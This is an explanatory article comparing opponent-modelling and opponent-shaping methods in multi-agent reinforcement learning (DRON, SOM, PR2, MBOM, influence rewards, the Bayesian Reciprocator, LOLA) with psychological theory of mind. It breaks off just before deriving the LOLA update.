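# Opponent modelling and opponent shaping as implicit theory of mind in learning agents

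## Theory of mind, false beliefs and agents that learn from each other

Opponent modelling and opponent shaping are two families of methods in multi-agent reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which several agents (here, computer programs) learn by trial and error in a shared environment. In opponent modelling, an agent learns to predict some feature of another agent, such as its next action, its goal or its policy (the rule it uses to pick actions). In opponent shaping, an agent chooses its own behaviour to influence how another agent's policy or beliefs change. "Opponent" usually means any other agent in the environment, whether partner or rival, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) uses the word this way.

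People who build these agents often borrow terms from psychology. In *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, for example, Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026) start from the human habit of reasoning about what others believe, which they describe as central to theory of mind. Whether that term fits the agents depends on what psychologists meant by it.

### Theory of mind and the Sally-Anne task

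In a paper about chimpanzees, Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it imputes mental states to itself and to others. They called this a theory because nobody can observe the states directly and because the inferences yield predictions about behaviour. They thought purpose or intention was the state that people impute most widely, followed closely by knowledge, belief, doubt, guessing and pretending. Work on learning agents also deals with influencing behaviour, so a workable definition is the capacity to attribute states such as beliefs and goals to others and to use them to predict or influence what they do.

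Sarah, a fourteen-year-old chimpanzee, watched four thirty-second videotapes of a human actor struggling to get at some bananas. The bananas hung overhead or lay outside the cage, behind a box, or behind a box full of cement blocks. After each tape, Sarah chose between two photographs, one of which showed the actor solving the problem. She chose correctly in 21 of 24 trials, and all three errors were on the tape with the cement blocks.

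Premack and Woodruff preferred the explanation that Sarah took the actor to want the banana and to know how to get it, but they conceded that this experiment could not establish that. Sarah had spent her life reaching for things and climbing on things, so she might have recognised a familiar sequence and picked the picture that completed it, which they called the associationist reading. On a third reading, she picked what she would have done herself. They thought novel situations could distinguish a theory of mind from association, because a theory still gives a prediction when there is no familiar sequence to complete. The same doubt applies to any artificial agent that has played one game many thousands of times, since almost nothing in that game is novel to it.

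Attributions of mental states can also be nested, as in Premack and Woodruff's example "Mary knows that John thinks he will win". The most important nested case for interacting agents is second-order theory of mind, in which one agent represents what another agent thinks about it.

Psychologists settled on the false-belief test because a subject cannot pass it just by looking at the world. *Three-year-olds’ theories of mind in actions and words* gives the usual version. Sally puts a marble in her basket and goes out to play. While she is away, Anne moves the marble to a box. The child is asked where Sally will look when she comes back. A child who considers what Sally believes answers "in the basket", while one who considers only what Sally wants and where the marble really is answers "in the box". Sally's belief has to be false because, if she had watched Anne move the marble, both children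 would give the same answer.

*Why Do Children From Age 4 Fail True Belief Tasks?* calls the false belief task the litmus test of meta-representation, the ability to represent how someone else represents the world, and says that children begin to pass it at around age four. Younger children tend to fail systematically, pointing to where the object actually is rather than guessing.

### How a reinforcement-learning agent learns

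A reinforcement-learning agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action, and receives a number called the reward. Its policy, written $\pi$, gives the probability of each action in each situation. In most current agents, a neural network computes these probabilities, and the agent learns by adjusting numbers inside the network, which are called the policy's parameters and written $\theta$.

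The agent tries to increase its return, which is the sum of its rewards from now on with later rewards counting for less:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. The overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the example of $\gamma = 0.99$, at which a reward of 1 that arrives after 15 steps is worth 0.86. The value function $V$ is the return that an agent can expect on average, given how it behaves. With two agents in the environment, each agent's value depends on how both behave, so the value functions $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ and $V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ each take both agents' parameters.

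A policy-gradient method improves the policy in small steps:

$$\theta^1 \leftarrow \theta^1 + \delta\, \nabla_{\theta^1} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

The gradient $\nabla_{\theta^1} V^1$ lists, for each parameter, the rate at which the agent's value would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. The step size $\delta$ sets how far the agent moves, and repeated steps take it uphill on $V^1$.

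Outside very simple games, no agent can calculate $V^1$ exactly, so it estimates the slopes from episodes it has played. The classic method is REINFORCE, to which the survey *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces the whole approach. After a batch of episodes, the agent compares the return that followed each action with a baseline, roughly the return it would normally expect from that situation. The update makes the action more probable if the return was above the baseline and less probable if it was below. Researchers call this kind of learning model-free because the agent learns from the rewards its actions bring, without an explicit model of what produces them.

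### The naive learner

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, use the term "naive learner" for an agent that follows only the update above. It improves its own return while treating every other agent as a fixed part of the environment.

The naive learner's gradient measures how $V^1$ changes when $\theta^1$ moves and everything else, including $\theta^2$, stays fixed. But the second agent is learning too. Its next update depends on the rewards it has been getting, which depend partly on what the first agent did, so the next value of $\theta^2$ depends on $\theta^1$. The naive learner's update has no term for that dependence, which amounts to treating it as zero.

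A naive learner still responds to what other agents do, because their actions affect its rewards. When another agent changes its behaviour, the next batch of episodes reflects the change and the naive learner adjusts. But it adjusts only afterwards, and in the same way it would adjust to a door that had begun to stick, because its update rule does not distinguish another learner from a changing part of the environment.

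Hernandez-Leal and colleagues explain that the guarantees proved for single-agent learning assume a stationary environment, one whose rules do not change. Single-agent methods therefore suffice when the other agents follow fixed policies. If the other agents are learning, the best response to them keeps changing and the guarantees no longer hold. Opponent shaping drops the assumption of stationarity. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) describes shaping algorithms as ones that assume the other players are learning agents and try to influence how they learn.

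### Two games: the iterated prisoner's dilemma and the Coin Game

Most of the experiments on shaping use one of two small games, in which the difference between naive and less naive learning is easy to see. In the prisoner's dilemma each of two players either cooperates or defects. Foerster and colleagues used these payoffs, with the first player's listed first:

| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
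|---|---|---|
| **First player cooperates** | −1, −1 | −3, 0 |
| **First player defects** | 0, −3 | −2, −2 |

In a one-round game, defecting is better whatever the other player does, since 0 beats −1 and −2 beats −3. Both players therefore defect and get −2 each, although they would get −1 each if both cooperated.

In the iterated version, the same two players play repeatedly and can react to earlier rounds. The best-known strategy is tit-for-tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. It won a tournament of computer strategies organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. Two tit-for-tat players always cooperate and average −1 a round. Even a purely selfish player does better by cooperating with tit-for-tat. A player who always defects against it gets 0 in the first round and −2 in every later round. With the discount factor of 0.96 that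 Foerster and colleagues chose, this gives a discounted average of −1.92 a round, compared with −1 for steady cooperation.

Naive learners rarely find their way there. Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a memory of one round, so that five probabilities fix its policy completely: the chance of cooperating at the start, and the chance of cooperating after each of the four possible outcomes. Then they let pairs of naive learners train with exact gradients. Over 50 runs the pairs ended up averaging −1.98 a round, which is mutual defection almost all the time. (Pairs that used the authors' own method, LOLA, averaged −1.06.)

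A rough calculation shows why the naive pairs learn to defect. Suppose that early in training the other player cooperates half the time, regardless of earlier moves. Defecting against such a player brings −1 a round on average, and cooperating brings −2. The gradient therefore points towards defection for both players, and once both defect, neither can do better by changing alone. Cooperation would be worthwhile against an opponent that rewards it, but at this stage neither player has any reason to become one.

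Players in this game can respond to each other in two ways. A tit-for-tat player responds to its partner within a game by following a fixed rule, while a learner changes its rule. In the policy-gradient experiments of Foerster and colleagues, learners do so only between batches of games. A naive learner copes well with an opponent whose rule is fixed. Against an unchanging tit-for-tat player, for example, it faces an ordinary stationary problem, and the solution is to cooperate. It has trouble when the opponent's rule changes. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues give the example of an agent that has learned the best reply to an opponent who defects at random three times out of four. When the opponent switches to tit-for-tat, that reply is no longer any good. A shaper tries to influence how its opponent's rule changes and which rule it ends up with.

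The Coin Game extends the same dilemma over many moves. Foerster and colleagues took it from earlier work by Lerer and Peysakhovich. Two agents, one red and one blue, move around a small grid containing a single coin, which is randomly red or blue. An agent picks up the coin by stepping onto it, and a new one appears somewhere else. Whoever takes a coin gains one point, but if it is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses two points.

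If both agents take every coin they can reach, each coin gives its taker one point, but the other agent loses two points for about half of them, so each agent scores zero on average. If each took only coins of its own colour, every coin would add a point and neither agent would lose any. Because the game has no explicit action for cooperating, an agent cooperates by leaving a coin of the other's colour when it could take it. It has to learn this using a recurrent neural network, which carries a memory from step to step and takes the grid as an image. The naive learners in the experiment never learned to cooperate and collected coins of both colours indiscriminately.

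### OpenAI's claim and the questions it raises

LOLA's developers themselves linked these games to theory of mind. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness, by Foerster and colleagues) was a joint project of OpenAI and the University of Oxford. OpenAI's announcement, *Learning to model other minds* (14 September 2017), calls the algorithm "a small step towards agents that model other minds". It describes an agent, Alice, who works out how the next learning step of another agent, Bob, depends on her policy, and then adjusts that policy so that Bob's step turns out better for her. OpenAI wrote that people collaborate well partly because they have a theory of mind about one another. Representations of that kind, it said, had so far been "absent from deep multi-agent reinforcement learning", and state-of-the-art agents made no distinction in principle between another learner and a tree.

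The remark about the tree is a fair description of naive learners, but "absent" is true only of deep learning, meaning learning with large neural networks. Hernandez-Leal and colleagues sort methods for coping with other learners into five categories of increasing sophistication: ignore them, forget old data, respond to one assumed type of opponent, learn a model of the opponent, and theory of mind. Their example of theory of mind dates from 2000. Their definition is also stricter than OpenAI's, since it requires an agent to model its opponent as modelling it in turn, whereas basic LOLA assumes that Bob is a naive learner, who models nobody. The paper by Foerster and colleagues is more cautious than the announcement, and presents LOLA as a step towards "reasoning over the learning behaviour of other agents".

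It is unclear whether this counts as mind modelling. Alice's calculation uses Bob's parameters, the way his update responds to her policy, and the effect of that update on her own return. None of these is a belief. The calculation may include something like a goal, because Alice cannot work out Bob's update without his value function, the quantity he is trying to increase. One could say that she attributes a goal to him, or that she measures a slope. Choosing between these descriptions is harder for methods that do not write the opponent's update into the agent's own learning rule. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (2025), which extends shaping to language models, puts these methods in a second family, whose agents learn to shape by observing how their actions influence the opponent's updates. Such an agent might steer Bob very effectively through learned associations alone, which is how the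 associationist explained Sarah's behaviour.

*Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games* (2023) defines shaping as "acting to manipulate the coplayer's learning dynamics". Perhaps "manipulate" is meant only in the sense that an engineer manipulates a variable. Still, when Alice shapes Bob, she changes how he will tend to act, she does it for her own benefit, and he cannot notice if he is a naive learner. But when two players shape each other into tit-for-tat, each gets about −1 a round instead of −2. It would be odd to call Bob a victim in that case, so influence alone is not enough to make shaping manipulative.

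It is also unclear whether a false-belief test would detect the ability to shape an opponent. In the Sally-Anne task, the subject predicts one action from a belief that stays fixed while the subject reasons about it. A shaper has to predict how what Sally learns from today's search will change what she tends to do next week. An agent could have either ability without the other. It might predict everything Sally does without recognising that its own behaviour is training her, while a LOLA agent can steer a learner through a thousand updates without being able to represent the thought that a marble is in a basket.

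## Networks that predict what another agent will do

The designer of an opponent-modelling agent has to decide what the agent observes about the other player, what it predicts from those observations, and how it uses the prediction to choose its own actions. The last decision is easy to overlook. In one experiment described below, two agents correctly predicted about half of their partner's moves but still could not identify which coins their partner was trying to collect.

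### An opponent network beside the value network

*BRExIt* (2022), a later paper on opponent modelling in game-playing agents, counts the Deep Reinforcement Opponent Network (DRON) among the first systems to combine opponent modelling with deep reinforcement learning. He, Boyd-Graber and colleagues (2016), in *Opponent Modeling in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, built it on top of the deep Q-network, or DQN. A DQN does not adjust a policy directly. It learns $Q(s,a)$, the return to expect from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and playing well afterwards, and then picks the action with the highest value. Training reduces the squared gap between the current estimate and one that uses the reward $r$ just received and the next state $s'$:

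$$L = \left(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') - Q(s, a)\right)^2$$

With a second player, the value of an action also depends on that player's action $o$, so $Q(s,a)$ is really an average over what the opponent might do:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_o \pi^o(o \mid s)\, Q(s,a,o)$$

A naive learner treats this average as a fixed part of the environment, but if the opponent's policy $\pi^o$ varies, the right average depends on which opponent the learner is facing.

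DRON's second network is there to supply that information. It takes in a summary of the opponent's past behaviour. For a small soccer game, He and colleagues chose the summary by hand: how often the opponent had approached the agent, avoided it, headed for either goal or stood still, what it did last, and how often the agent had lost the ball to it. In the simpler version of DRON, the agent joins this network's output to its encoding of the game state and computes the Q-values from both. In the other version, called a mixture of experts, several small networks each produce their own Q-values and the opponent network sets their weights:

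$$Q(s,a) = \sum_i w_i\, Q_i(s,a)$$

The weights are positive and add up to 1. Ideally each expert holds the values that suit one type of opponent, and the agent shifts weight between experts as it sees more of the opponent's play.

The loss above trains DRON's opponent network only on errors in the Q-values, not on predictions of the opponent's next move, because He and colleagues wanted high reward rather than an accurate simulation of the opponent. They also tried adding a prediction target, trained with the cross-entropy loss $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the network gave to the opponent's actual action.

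The soccer opponent followed fixed rules and chose at random, before each game, whether to attack or defend. Over the last 10 of 50 training rounds, a plain DQN averaged a reward of 0.616 per game, the simpler DRON 0.660 and the mixture-of-experts version 0.675. Also training the opponent network to predict the opponent's actions raised the simpler version's average to 0.672 and lowered the mixture's to 0.664, so explicit prediction made hardly any difference.

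DRON's whole advantage over the plain DQN came from games against attackers. In those games the plain DQN scored 0.811, the two DRONs scored 0.875 and 0.870, and a DQN trained only against attackers scored 0.897. Against the defender, the plain DQN scored 0.498, slightly more than either DRON. The plain DQN had learned a compromise strategy that did less well against attackers, while DRON had learned to recognise which of two situations it was in and play accordingly. This is useful, but the same architecture could also learn to distinguish situations with no opponent to model, such as windy and calm days, by watching the trees.

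A successor called DPIQN merged the two networks into one and, as *BRExIt* explains, reused the parameters of the opponent-modelling part inside the Q-function.

### Inferring a goal with one's own policy

In *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) proposed Self Other-Modeling (SOM), a method for inferring the other player's goal rather than its strategy. The agent searches for the goal that would have led it to act as the other player just did.

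SOM needs only one set of parameters $\theta$. The agent's network $f$ takes the state, the agent's own goal $z_{\text{self}}$ and its current estimate $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$ of the other player's goal, and returns a policy and a value. To interpret the other player, the agent runs the same network from that player's position on the grid, with the two goals swapped. It then compares the resulting policy with the action $a_{\text{other}}$ that it observed:

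$$L(\tilde z_{\text{other}}) = -\log \pi_\theta\left(a_{\text{other}} \mid s_{\text{other}}, \tilde z_{\text{other}}, z_{\text{self}}\right)$$

This is the cross-entropy loss again. Ordinary training would reduce it by changing $\theta$, but during an episode SOM changes only the goal estimate $\tilde z_{\text{other}}$. The estimate starts uniform over the possible goals. After each observed move, the agent usually takes ten gradient steps on the estimate, then feeds the most likely goal into its own policy. SOM updates $\theta$ in response to reward when the episode ends.

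The main test was a coin game with different rules from the Coin Game of Foerster and colleagues. Two agents moved around a grid with four coins in each of three colours. The game secretly assigned each agent a colour, and both received the same reward at the end:

$$R = n_1^2 + n_2^2 - n_3^2$$

Here $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of coins the pair collected in the two assigned colours, and $n_3$ is the number in the third. Each agent knew its own colour and had to work out its partner's from how the partner moved.

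Raileanu and colleagues compared SOM with an agent that had no model of its partner and with two agents that learned to predict the partner's next action, one of them adapted from DRON. These three agents collected as many coins of the useless third colour as of their partner's colour. SOM collected significantly more of its partner's colour, though fewer of it than of its own. The two action predictors were right about half the time in a game with five possible actions, but Raileanu and colleagues point out that they never learned to distinguish the coins that raised their reward from those that lowered it.

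In a second game, two rivals competed for the ingredients of overlapping recipes, and SOM won about 75–80% of its games against each of the three other agents. An agent that was told its rival's goal beat SOM by a wide margin, so SOM's goal inference still had much room to improve. SOM had a smaller lead in a third game, in which one player had to stand on a switch to hold a door open for the other. It usually needed more moves to identify the goal in this game, and it had to learn both roles before it could use its own policy to explain a partner's actions in the other role.

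That difficulty follows from SOM's design. Premack and Woodruff considered the possibility that Sarah chose the photograph showing what she would have done herself, and SOM similarly predicts the other player's actions from what the agent would do in that player's position. This works as long as the other player resembles the agent. Raileanu and colleagues list deviations from that assumption as future work.

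The inputs limit SOM too. It can represent that the other player wants something, but it takes that player's situation from the true state of the grid. In the Sally-Anne task, it could represent that Sally wants the marble but not that she is wrong about where it is. It also uses its own true goal, $z_{\text{self}}$, where the network expects the other player's estimate of that goal. In effect, it treats the other player as already knowing its goal, although neither player is told the other's goal in these games.

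### When a habit predicts as well as a goal

An agent can predict half of its partner's moves and still learn nothing useful about the partner's goals, possibly because much behaviour is predictable from earlier behaviour alone.

Suppose Bob stands in the middle of a corridor with a red coin at the left end and a blue coin at the right. He wants the red coin in half of all episodes and the blue coin in the other half. At each step he moves towards the coin he wants with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. An observer sees his first step and has to predict the second.

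One observer just keeps counts. After many episodes it finds that a step left is followed by another step left 82% of the time. Another observer infers a goal. A first step to the left makes it 90% likely that Bob wants red, and the chance of a second step left is therefore

$$0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$$

The two predictions are identical, and they stay identical for longer histories if the first observer keeps a separate count for each history. Therefore, no test in this corridor would distinguish the observers.

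Now swap the coins after Bob's first step. The counting observer has no reason to change its answer and still predicts another step left with probability 0.82. The other observer still thinks Bob probably wants red, but red is now on the right, so the probability of a step left falls to

$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

This is also how often Bob actually goes left. SOM's structure allows it to give this second answer, provided that its own policy responds correctly when coins change places.

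The test works only if the training episodes contain no swaps. An observer trained on swaps could learn the 0.18 by counting separately for each arrangement of the coins, so passing would show nothing about goals. Premack and Woodruff made the same point about novel situations. It creates a problem for reinforcement learning, where the usual remedy for failing in a new situation is to add that situation to the training data, after which it can no longer serve as a test. A large network trained on thousands of arrangements may well represent a goal more easily than it stores every case, but its score on those arrangements would not show which it had done.

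### Predicting a response to one's own action: PR2 and MBOM

DRON and SOM predict what the other player will do. Neither asks how the other player would respond to the particular action that the agent is now considering. Wen, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilistic Recursive Reasoning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, put that question into the learning rule. Their framework, PR2, writes the probability of a pair of actions, $a$ for the agent and $o$ for the opponent, as

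$$\pi(a, o \mid s) = \pi(a \mid s)\, \rho(o \mid s, a)$$

Most methods would use $\pi^o(o \mid s)$ as the second factor. The players move simultaneously, so the opponent cannot actually see $a$. The term $\rho$ stands for the agent's guess about what an opponent who anticipated $a$ would do. When the agent improves its policy, it values each of its actions by averaging over these guessed responses:

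$$\bar Q(s,a) = \sum_o \rho(o \mid s,a)\, Q(s,a,o)$$

Wen and colleagues describe this as reasoning of the form "I believe that you believe that I believe". They stop at one level of recursion, citing psychological findings that people reason at one or two levels on average.

It matters a great deal where $\rho$ comes from. Wen and colleagues fit it so that the games it generates resemble an ideal set of games, in which a game is more probable the more reward it brings the agent. The best fit turns out to be

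$$\rho(o \mid s,a) = \frac{\exp Q(s,a,o)}{\sum_{o'} \exp Q(s,a,o')}$$

The $Q$ in this formula is the agent's own. Suppose that, after some action, the opponent has two possible replies, worth 2 and 0 to the agent. The formula gives the first reply a probability of 0.88. That is a sensible forecast if the two players want the same thing, but a rival would pick the second reply. *Learning Rational Strategies for Temporal Objectives in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which uses a variant of PR2 for discrete actions, warns that the response model comes from the agent's own value estimates and need not match what opponents do.

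PR2's most striking result comes from a game in which two players each pick a number between −10 and 10 and both receive the same reward. The reward has a low peak worth 0 at (−5, −5) and a high peak worth 10 at (5, 5), with a deep valley in between. Pairs of PR2 agents found the high peak even though they started from (0, 0), where the slope leads to the low one. The other methods all ended up at the low peak, though one occasionally escaped. When Wen and colleagues paired a PR2 agent with a different kind of learner, the pair did no better than the low peak.

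PR2 agents had mixed results in competitive games. They beat most of the other methods in chasing and hiding games, which suggests that an agent can compete even if it expects its opponents to reply helpfully. But they lost to MADDPG, whose agents train with access to everyone's policies, and did particularly badly in a game that rewards deceiving an adversary. Wen and colleagues attribute the losses to MADDPG's privileged access. They may be right, but an agent that expects helpful replies from an adversary would also be bad at deceiving it, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

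Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Based Opponent Modeling*, took a more literal approach to recursion. Their method, MBOM, gives the agent a learned simulator, a network that predicts the next state and the rewards from the current state and both players' actions. The agent first fits an ordinary model of the opponent, the level-0 model, to the actions it has observed. Then it uses the simulator to find out how the opponent could do better. For each action open to the opponent, it tries out random continuations over the next $k$ steps and keeps the action that leads to the best one:

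$$o_t^* = \arg\max_{o_t} \max_{o_{t+1}, \dots, o_{t+k}} \sum_{j=0}^{k} \gamma^j r^o_{t+j}$$

During these simulations, the agent's own moves are its responses to the level-0 model. Training that model further on the improved actions $o^*$ gives a level-1 model, which represents an opponent that has adapted to those responses. Repeating the procedure gives higher levels. The reward $r^o$ is the opponent's, which avoids PR2's problem, but the agent has to know it. Yu and colleagues can derive it when the players' interests are exactly opposed or exactly aligned. Otherwise, they assume that the agent can observe it while gathering training data.

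Since the agent does not know how far its opponent has adapted, it mixes the levels. Each new action $o$ raises the weight of the levels that had made it probable, by Bayes' rule:

$$p(m \mid o) \propto \tilde\pi_m(o \mid s)\, p(m)$$

Here $\tilde\pi_m$ is the level-$m$ model and $p(m)$ its previous weight. The agent then conditions its policy on the mixture.

Yu and colleagues tested MBOM in a penalty-style football game, with the agent as goalkeeper, against three kinds of shooter: one with a fixed policy, a naive learner, and one that predicted the goalkeeper's actions and responded to the prediction. The table shows the goalkeeper's win rate as a percentage. PPO is a standard single-agent method, LOLA-DiCE is a variant of LOLA, and Meta-MAPG combines a LOLA-like term with training across many opponents.

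| Goalkeeper | Fixed shooter | Naive learner | Predicting shooter |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 40.6 | 21.5 | 25.8 |
| LOLA-DiCE | 33.0 | 25.2 | 18.4 |
| Meta-MAPG | 44.4 | 36.6 | 31.1 |
| MBOM | 59.5 | 51.3 | 64.2 |

When Yu and colleagues removed MBOM's higher levels and kept only level 0, which is ordinary action prediction, it did about as well as before against fixed opponents, so action prediction is enough in that case. It did worse against the two types of opponent that adapt. Recursion helps against these, but more levels are not always better because errors accumulate from one level to the next.

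They also ran the Coin Game described in the previous section, but had both agents maximise the sum of their rewards, which removes the dilemma. PPO learned to cooperate quickly and MBOM did only slightly better, but neither result applies to agents that maximise only their own rewards.

Of the designs discussed so far, MBOM comes closest to representing an opponent that learns. It tracks the opponent's learning but is not designed to direct it.

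### A reward for changing what others do

In the designs above, the prediction helps the agent choose actions that earn more of its existing reward. In *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018) used predictions to change the reward itself. Their agent receives $\alpha e + \beta c$, where $e$ is the reward from the game, $c$ is a bonus for influencing others, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ weight the two.

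To calculate the bonus, the agent considers the actions $\tilde a^k$ that it could have taken in place of its actual action $a^k$ and works out what each other agent $j$ would probably have done in response. Averaging over these alternatives shows how $j$ would behave without knowing what $k$ did. The bonus is the distance between that average and $j$'s behaviour given the actual action:

$$c^k = \sum_{j \neq k} D_{KL}\left[\, p(a^j \mid a^k, s^j) \,\Big\|\, \sum_{\tilde a^k} p(a^j \mid \tilde a^k, s^j)\, p(\tilde a^k \mid s^j) \right]$$

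The Kullback–Leibler divergence, $D_{KL}$, is zero when two probability distributions are the same and grows as they become more different. Suppose that $j$ goes left with probability 0.9 if $k$ goes left and with probability 0.1 if $k$ goes right, and that $k$ goes each way half the time. On average $j$ goes left half the time, and going left earns $k$ a bonus of 0.37. If $j$ ignores $k$, the bonus is zero.

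In the first experiments, the agents computed these probabilities directly from each other's policy networks. Jaques and colleagues then gave each agent a "model of other agents" to use instead. This model consists of extra layers in the agent's network that predict everyone's next actions from their last actions and the agent's own view of the game. The layers learn from observed behaviour through a cross-entropy loss. Since the predictions are less reliable for agents out of sight, an agent gets the bonus only for influencing those it can see.

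Five agents played two games that reward restraint. In Cleanup, apples grow only if an agent spends time cleaning a river. In Harvest, apples grow back more slowly when fewer are left nearby. The table shows the group's total reward at the end of training. A3C is the standard method on which the influence agents are built, and "inequity aversion" is an earlier method that penalises an agent when its rewards differ too much from the group's.

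| Agents | Cleanup | Harvest |
|---|---|---|
| A3C alone | 89 | 485 |
| Inequity aversion | 275 | 750 |
| Influence bonus, direct access to policies | 190 | 1,073 |
| Influence bonus, learned model of others | 392 | 588 |

Jaques and colleagues' claim that influence agents beat the previous best in both games holds only if one picks a different version for each game, since the learned-model version fell well short of inequity aversion in Harvest. That version still beat A3C in both games, and unlike inequity aversion, it did not need to see other agents' rewards. A control agent with the same predictive layers but no bonus also improved on A3C, though by less. Learning to predict others therefore has some benefit on its own, perhaps because it leads the network to encode more useful features of the game.

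In the version with direct access to policies, one influencer in Cleanup developed a rudimentary signal. It moved only when it was going after an apple, so its movement indicated to another agent that there were apples outside that agent's view. In a separate test, where one agent could release another from a box, influence agents did so in 88% of episodes and ordinary A3C agents never did.

However, *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) notes that the bonus does not depend on whether the influence benefits the agent or its targets. Jaques and colleagues accept that an agent might influence others in uncooperative ways. Opening the box earned a large bonus because it changed what the trapped agent could do, and shutting a free agent in would presumably have earned one too.

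Unlike shaping, this is influence over another agent's next action, with that agent's policy held fixed.

### What the networks encode

Jaques and colleagues claim that predicting other agents in this way requires an agent to model their internal states implicitly. They compare their model to work on ToMnet, a network trained to predict agents from their observed behaviour. We cannot confirm the claim from the rewards in the table, because a network that had learned useful habits without modelling internal states might get rewards just as high.

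Researchers usually examine what a network encodes by probing it. They record the activations of its hidden layers and train a small classifier to predict some property from them, such as the colour that a partner is collecting. If the classifier succeeds on new episodes, the activations contain that information. In the coin game of Raileanu and colleagues, the action predictors may never have encoded the partner's colour, or they may have encoded it without the policy learning to use it. Probing would distinguish between these two possibilities, which counting coins cannot do.

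However, a probe can seem to find a goal in a network that doesn't represent one. In the corridor, the counting observer stores only that Bob's last step was to the left, yet a classifier trained on that memory would identify Bob's goal with 90% accuracy. Better tests are to swap the coins, or to alter the supposed goal inside the network and check whether the predictions change to match.

SOM is easier to examine because its estimate of the goal is a separate vector that can be compared with the true goal. Raileanu and colleagues counted an inference as correct only if the estimate reached the right goal and stayed there until the end of the game. SOM inferred the goal correctly in roughly 60–80% of episodes. In the coin and recipe games, its correct inferences had usually settled on the goal within five steps. Performing five gradient steps on the estimate after each move, instead of one,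 raised the reward in the coin game by 6.9%. Together with the coins that SOM collected, these results are good evidence that it infers a goal and acts on it. But SOM infers goals because its designers built in a separate goal estimate and a list of possible goals, so its success is little evidence of whether a network trained only to predict actions would learn to represent goals.

### Explicit inference: the Bayesian Reciprocator

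Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues (2025), in *Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind*, left nothing to be discovered by a probe. Their agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, keeps an explicit probability for each motive that another player might have. It values its own payoff $R_i$ plus the payoffs of others, weighted by its belief that they share its outlook:

$$U_i = R_i + \sum_{j \neq i} R_j\, B_{ij}(U = U_i)$$

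$B_{ij}(U = U_i)$ is agent $i$'s degree of belief that player $j$ has the same utility function as $i$. Agent $i$ treats $j$'s payoff as its own when this belief is near 1 and is selfish when it is near 0. After each action by $j$, the agent updates the belief by Bayes' rule, using how likely the action would have been under each motive.

That likelihood depends on what $j$ believes about $i$. For example, in a game from the paper, one player, the donor, can either pay 1 to give the other player 3, or keep everything. Suppose Bob initially assigns a 50% probability to Alice being a Bayesian Reciprocator like him, 25% to her being selfish, and 25% to her being unconditionally altruistic. Suppose also that players do the opposite of what they intend 5% of the time.

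If Alice chooses first and keeps her money, Bob's belief that she is selfish rises to 86%, and his belief that she is a reciprocator falls to 9%. This is because a reciprocator in her place, also 50% confident about Bob, would have valued giving at $-1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 0.5$ and so would have given.

If Bob has just kept his own money, the same action by Alice means something else. She would now put only a 9% probability on his being a reciprocator. Giving would be worth $-1 + 0.09 \times 3$, which is negative, so even a reciprocator would keep. Bob ends up 66% confident that Alice is a reciprocator. He can tell retaliation from greed only because he represents what Alice thinks of him, which is second-order theory of mind in the strict sense. SOM could not make this distinction because it assumes that its partner already knows its goal.

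Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues tested the Bayesian Reciprocator in simulated evolution, where more successful types of player become more common. A generator produced a new game for every interaction, varying the players, the options and the payoffs. Strategies such as tit-for-tat are undefined in these games because they require one move to be labelled as cooperation, whereas the Bayesian Reciprocator requires only the payoffs. It sustained cooperation in these games, and it outcompeted the standard fixed strategies in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. It quickly identified selfish partners but took longer to tell fellow reciprocators from altruists, as one would expect, since the two behave alike when their partners cooperate.

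The drawback is that the designers supplied the agent's theory of mind. They listed the possible motives in advance, so the agent can never infer one that is missing from the list. Nested beliefs also take a lot of computation. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues point out that the number of models grows exponentially if Alice has to model Bob modelling Carl modelling Alice, and that cutting the nesting off at a fixed depth gives unstable beliefs.

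The Bayesian Reciprocator models what others believe about it, but it chooses each action for the payoffs in the current game, without considering how the action will affect those beliefs.

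## Steering another agent's next learning step: LOLA and its successors

Unlike MBOM, LOLA is designed to direct its opponent's learning as well as predict it. To do this, it adds a single term to the naive learner's update.

### Deriving the LOLA update

A naive learner climbs $V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$ as if $\theta^2$ were fixed. Foerster and colleagues replaced this objective with the value that the agent would have after its opponent has learned once more:

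$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2)$$

Here $\Delta\theta^2$ is the opponent's anticipated step. If the step is small, a first-order Taylor expansion, which treats the function as a straight line over a short distance, gives

$$V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2 + \Delta\theta^2) \approx V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2) + (\Delta\theta^2)^\top \nabla_{\theta^2} V^1(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

The added term multiplies the change in each of the opponent's parameters by that parameter's effect on agent 1, and sums the results.

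LOLA then needs a value for $\Delta\theta^2$. It assumes that the opponent is a naive learner with step size $\eta$:

$$\Delta\theta^2 = \eta\, \nabla_{\theta^2} V^2(\theta^1, \theta^2)$$

This step depends on $\theta^1$, because what pays for the opponent depends on how agent 1 behaves. Substituting it into the expansion and differentiating with respect to $\theta^1$ gives the LOLA update:

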